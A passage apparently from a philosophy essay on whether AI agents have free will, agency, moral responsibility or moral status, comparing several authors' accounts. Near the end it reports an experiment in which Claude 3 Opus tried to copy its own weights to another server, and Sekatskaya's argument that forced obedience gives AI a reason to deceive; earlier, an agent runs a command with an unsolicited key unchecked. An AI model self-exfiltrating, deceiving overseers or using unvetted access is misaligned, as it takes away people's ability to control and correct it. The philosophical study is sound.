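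A program can always be described by its rules, without mentioning goals. A language model is a rule that takes each text to a set of probabilities, and an agent adds more rules for tools and memory. List would argue that such a description is impractical for a complex AI system, just as a neuron-by-neuron description is for a person. That is a good reason to talk about the system's goals, but a weaker reason to think it has more than one possible action, because someone with a faster computer might not need that assumption. List treats a good explanation as evidence of free will, not as what free will consists of, so a faster computer would change the evidence without changing the agent. The alternatives he means are at the level of agents, and they can exist even if the underlying circuits are deterministic.

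List sets out a test but leaves open which current systems pass it. According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, the Finnish philosopher and psychology researcher Frank Martela applied the same conditions to Voyager, an agent that plays the computer game Minecraft, and to an imaginary killer drone called Spitenik. He concluded that both have "functional" free will, because we need to assume they do to understand and predict them. Only the Voyager case is evidence about a real system, and the worry about faster computers applies to it as well. List also dislikes the word "functional", which he thinks makes this sound like a lesser kind of free will.

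### What a machine might still lack

Keith Farnsworth asked in 2017 whether a robot could have free will. His main doubt, as List reports it, was that present robots are not "Kantian wholes", which are, roughly, systems whose parts exist by means of one another and for the sake of the whole, as a bacterium's membrane and enzymes do. Robots do not make and maintain themselves in this way.

The OpenLife agents came a little closer to maintaining themselves, because every use of the model cost money and an agent that ran out would "die". Early in the project, one agent spent most of its daily budget on waking every five minutes and going back to sleep. A stranger bought one agent's book of essays for $5, but none of the agents earned enough to survive, and the researchers began paying each of them a basic income of $15 a day. Even an agent that paid its own bills would not rebuild its own chips.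 Farnsworth's doubt therefore still applies, although the autogen showed that self-maintenance does not guarantee volition.

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, also think that current AI systems fall short of even a bacterium. They argue that these systems pursue objectives that people have fixed, cannot adapt through experience, and cannot critically examine the values they acquired in training. The second claim now looks weak, because the agents on the island generally did better on later tasks than agents without their experience, and some discovered a technique that the island's designers had not known about. The first claim is harder to dismiss, though when we compared people with clocks, we found that having a maker with a purpose did not matter much.

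Sekatskaya (2026) argues in *Against Coercion* that chatbots wait for prompts because companies build them to take requests and give responses, and sees no deep reason why a machine could not initiate action. In animals, the ability to initiate action came long before the ability to reason, because even simple animals have to find food. Language models acquired reasoning first, and can analyse a problem while remaining wholly passive. Sekatskaya concludes that the link between initiating action and reasoning is an accident of evolution.

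OpenClaw supports this conclusion, since adding a timer to a model turns a passive system into one that starts tasks, without changing the model. It also suggests that we can learn very little about a system's mind from the fact that it starts tasks by itself. Sekatskaya thinks full digital agency would require more, including responsiveness to reasons, lasting memories and intentions, and a stable set of values that guides how the system changes itself. As a compatibilist, she does not think it would require openness.

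A system can start tasks by itself while having very little agency. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room, sets off from time to time to check for dust and switches itself off when the floor is clean. They are willing to call it an agent of a very limited kind, unlike a grain of sand that a current carries along a similar path. They treat agency as a profile of capacities, such as representing the surroundings, planning, learning and working without outside control, each of which comes in degrees. The ability to start something is only part of one of these capacities.

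The table compares the verdicts. Few of these writers discuss timers, so some entries apply their tests to cases they did not consider.

| Account | What it requires | Prompted chatbot | Timed agent | Long-running agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-part account | An open outcome that the system itself fixes | No | No | No |
| Nyholm | Acting independently of people | No | No | Doubtful: people start the run, but not each task |
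| List | Choice as clearly the best explanation | Possibly, while it answers | Possibly, while it runs | Possibly, with more initiative |
| Martela | List's three conditions | Not one of his cases | Yes, if it is like Voyager | Yes |
| Farnsworth | A whole that maintains itself | No | No | Not yet |
| Formosa and colleagues | Goals and values of its own | No | No | No, for current systems |
| Sekatskaya | Reasons, initiative and a lasting identity | Partly: it lacks initiative | Partly: its identity may not last | The best candidate |

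Under the two-part account, the answer is the same in all three columns because neither a timer nor a longer run adds anything the account requires. A long-running agent has more memories to draw on, and its earlier outputs influence its later ones. But each output still comes from the weights, the text and any random draw, so it is either predetermined or a matter of chance, like a chatbot's answer. This conclusion is firmer than the one about the cat because engineers built every step of the process and know where any chance comes in.

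### Starting is neither necessary nor sufficient

On the two-part account, starting a task is not sufficient for volition. A pendulum clock strikes twelve and the hand of the clock with the radioactive sample moves without anyone prompting them, but neither clock has volition. An AI agent that starts work on its own may be much more capable than either clock, but starting does not by itself show that the agent meets either condition.

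Starting a task is not necessary for volition either. Alice has to choose between lying and telling the truth because someone else asks her a question. The judge acts only because a prisoner's case has come before him, and a mouse sets off the cat's hunt. If any of them have volition, they exercise it in how they respond. A being that never did anything until spoken to could have as much volition as Alice if its answers were not predetermined and it decided them itself.

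A defender might reply that volition must include the power to begin, because an agent is supposed to be a source. This is partly right, since whatever an agent settles begins with the agent, but that need not be a whole task. When Alice answers truthfully, her telling the truth begins with her, on this account, even though she did not start the conversation. By contrast, the OpenClaw agent started a conversation with its message at half past two, but everything that determined the message was already in place.

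This also means we cannot measure volition by counting unprompted acts. In the OpenLife study, the number of spontaneous messages grew after the researchers changed the prompt, but that is no reason to think the new wording made the future less predetermined. An agent that acts unprompted more often may be more useful or more dangerous without being freer in this sense.

### Who is responsible?

An OpenLife agent called liv received an unsolicited email containing a key to an online service, and ran a command with the key before checking who had sent it. The result was not catastrophic, but if the command had wiped somebody's files, the sender, the researchers and the company that made the model might all have shared the blame. We can ask whether liv would have shared it too.

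On Steward's view, only agents can deserve blame, and an agent has to settle what happens. If liv's command was already fixed, or depended on a random draw, liv did not act in Steward's sense and cannot be to blame. Even if liv did settle something, that would not be enough for blame, since a starling settles where it hunts for worms and we don't blame it for killing them.

List reaches a similar position with a weaker notion of freedom. In his view, moral responsibility requires both free will and the ability to think in moral terms. He thinks great apes probably have free will but largely lack this ability. An AI agent could be in the same position, or it could eventually acquire the ability and become a candidate for blame. Martela agrees that free will alone is not enough for responsibility, but he expects responsibility to begin moving from developers to AI agents. He wants developers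 to give those agents "a moral compass from the start".

Keshet holds that the people and institutions that design, deploy and use these systems remain responsible, because language models cannot make commitments of their own. The two-part account reaches the same practical conclusion for different reasons. This does not make every owner guilty of whatever an agent does. The person who set a timer for checking email may have been unable to foresee the command that liv ran, just as someone who loosens a boulder may have good reason to think the valley is empty. Working out who should have foreseen what is a familiar problem, and it does not require deciding whether the agent has a will.

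### Moral status without openness

Whether we can blame an AI agent is a different question from whether we can wrong it. We can wrong a being if it has *moral status* as a *moral patient*, meaning that its interests matter for its own sake. Babies are moral patients long before anyone can hold them responsible. Formosa and colleagues give the example of a bear that steals food from campers. The bear is conscious and acts for a purpose, but it does not deserve moral blame.

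They think AI could produce the opposite case. A future system might make moral decisions well enough to count as a moral agent without feeling anything. Since they hold that only conscious beings can be moral patients, such a system would have duties, but nobody could wrong it.

This possibility depends on separating free will from consciousness, as List does. He defines free will by what an agent can do, which other people can in principle find out, and consciousness by what it is like to be that agent. A "philosophical zombie", an imaginary being that behaves just like a person but experiences nothing, could meet List's three conditions for free will. A being that passively had experiences, without controlling anything, would be conscious but would not have free will. The two may always occur together in people and other complex animals, but List sees no necessary connection between them.

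Others tie free will to consciousness, and List cites a 2022 paper by Giulio Tononi and colleagues as an example. Tononi is best known for a theory that consciousness depends on how far a system's parts affect one another and form a single whole. If free will requires consciousness, we could never tell from an AI agent's behaviour whether it is free, however much initiative it shows, and a zombie would only seem to choose. List's account explains behaviour more simply, but that does not show that Tononi and colleagues are wrong about what it takes for a choice to be somebody's own.

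The openness condition seems to have little to do with being a moral patient. A dog with a broken leg is in pain even if the state of the world a thousand years ago entailed that it would be. So although the two-part account denies an AI system one kind of control, it gives us no reason to disregard any interests the system may have.

Sekatskaya argues that agency could give AI systems a claim on us even if they lack openness and we don't know whether they are conscious. If future systems respond to reasons, keep a stable identity and try to preserve themselves, she thinks people should deal with them through a kind of social contract, because forcing them to obey would give them a reason to deceive us. She cites an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus tried to copy its own weights to another server in 35% to 80% of cases in one setting, compared with 0.5% in the baseline. The setting evidently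 matters a lot, because none of Szeider's agents tried to continue beyond the end of its session.

This is a reasonable argument for bargaining with a powerful system that can keep its side of a deal. It is less clear that the argument shows that the system has moral status. Companies also make contracts and pursue goals over many years, and List argues that they may meet his conditions for free will. Yet hardly anyone thinks closing a company wrongs it in the way killing a dog wrongs the dog. If AI agents matter for their own sake, it is probably because things can go well or badly *for* them, and neither a contract nor a capacity for choice guarantees that.

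Asking AI systems is not much help at present. At the end of his study, Szeider had each of the six models rate all eighteen histories on a scale from 1 (no experience) to 10 (experience as rich as a human's). GPT-5 gave its own histories a 1, while Claude Sonnet 4 gave its own an average of 8.3. The Gemini agent that had failed to predict its own behaviour received ratings from 1 to 9, depending on which model rated it.
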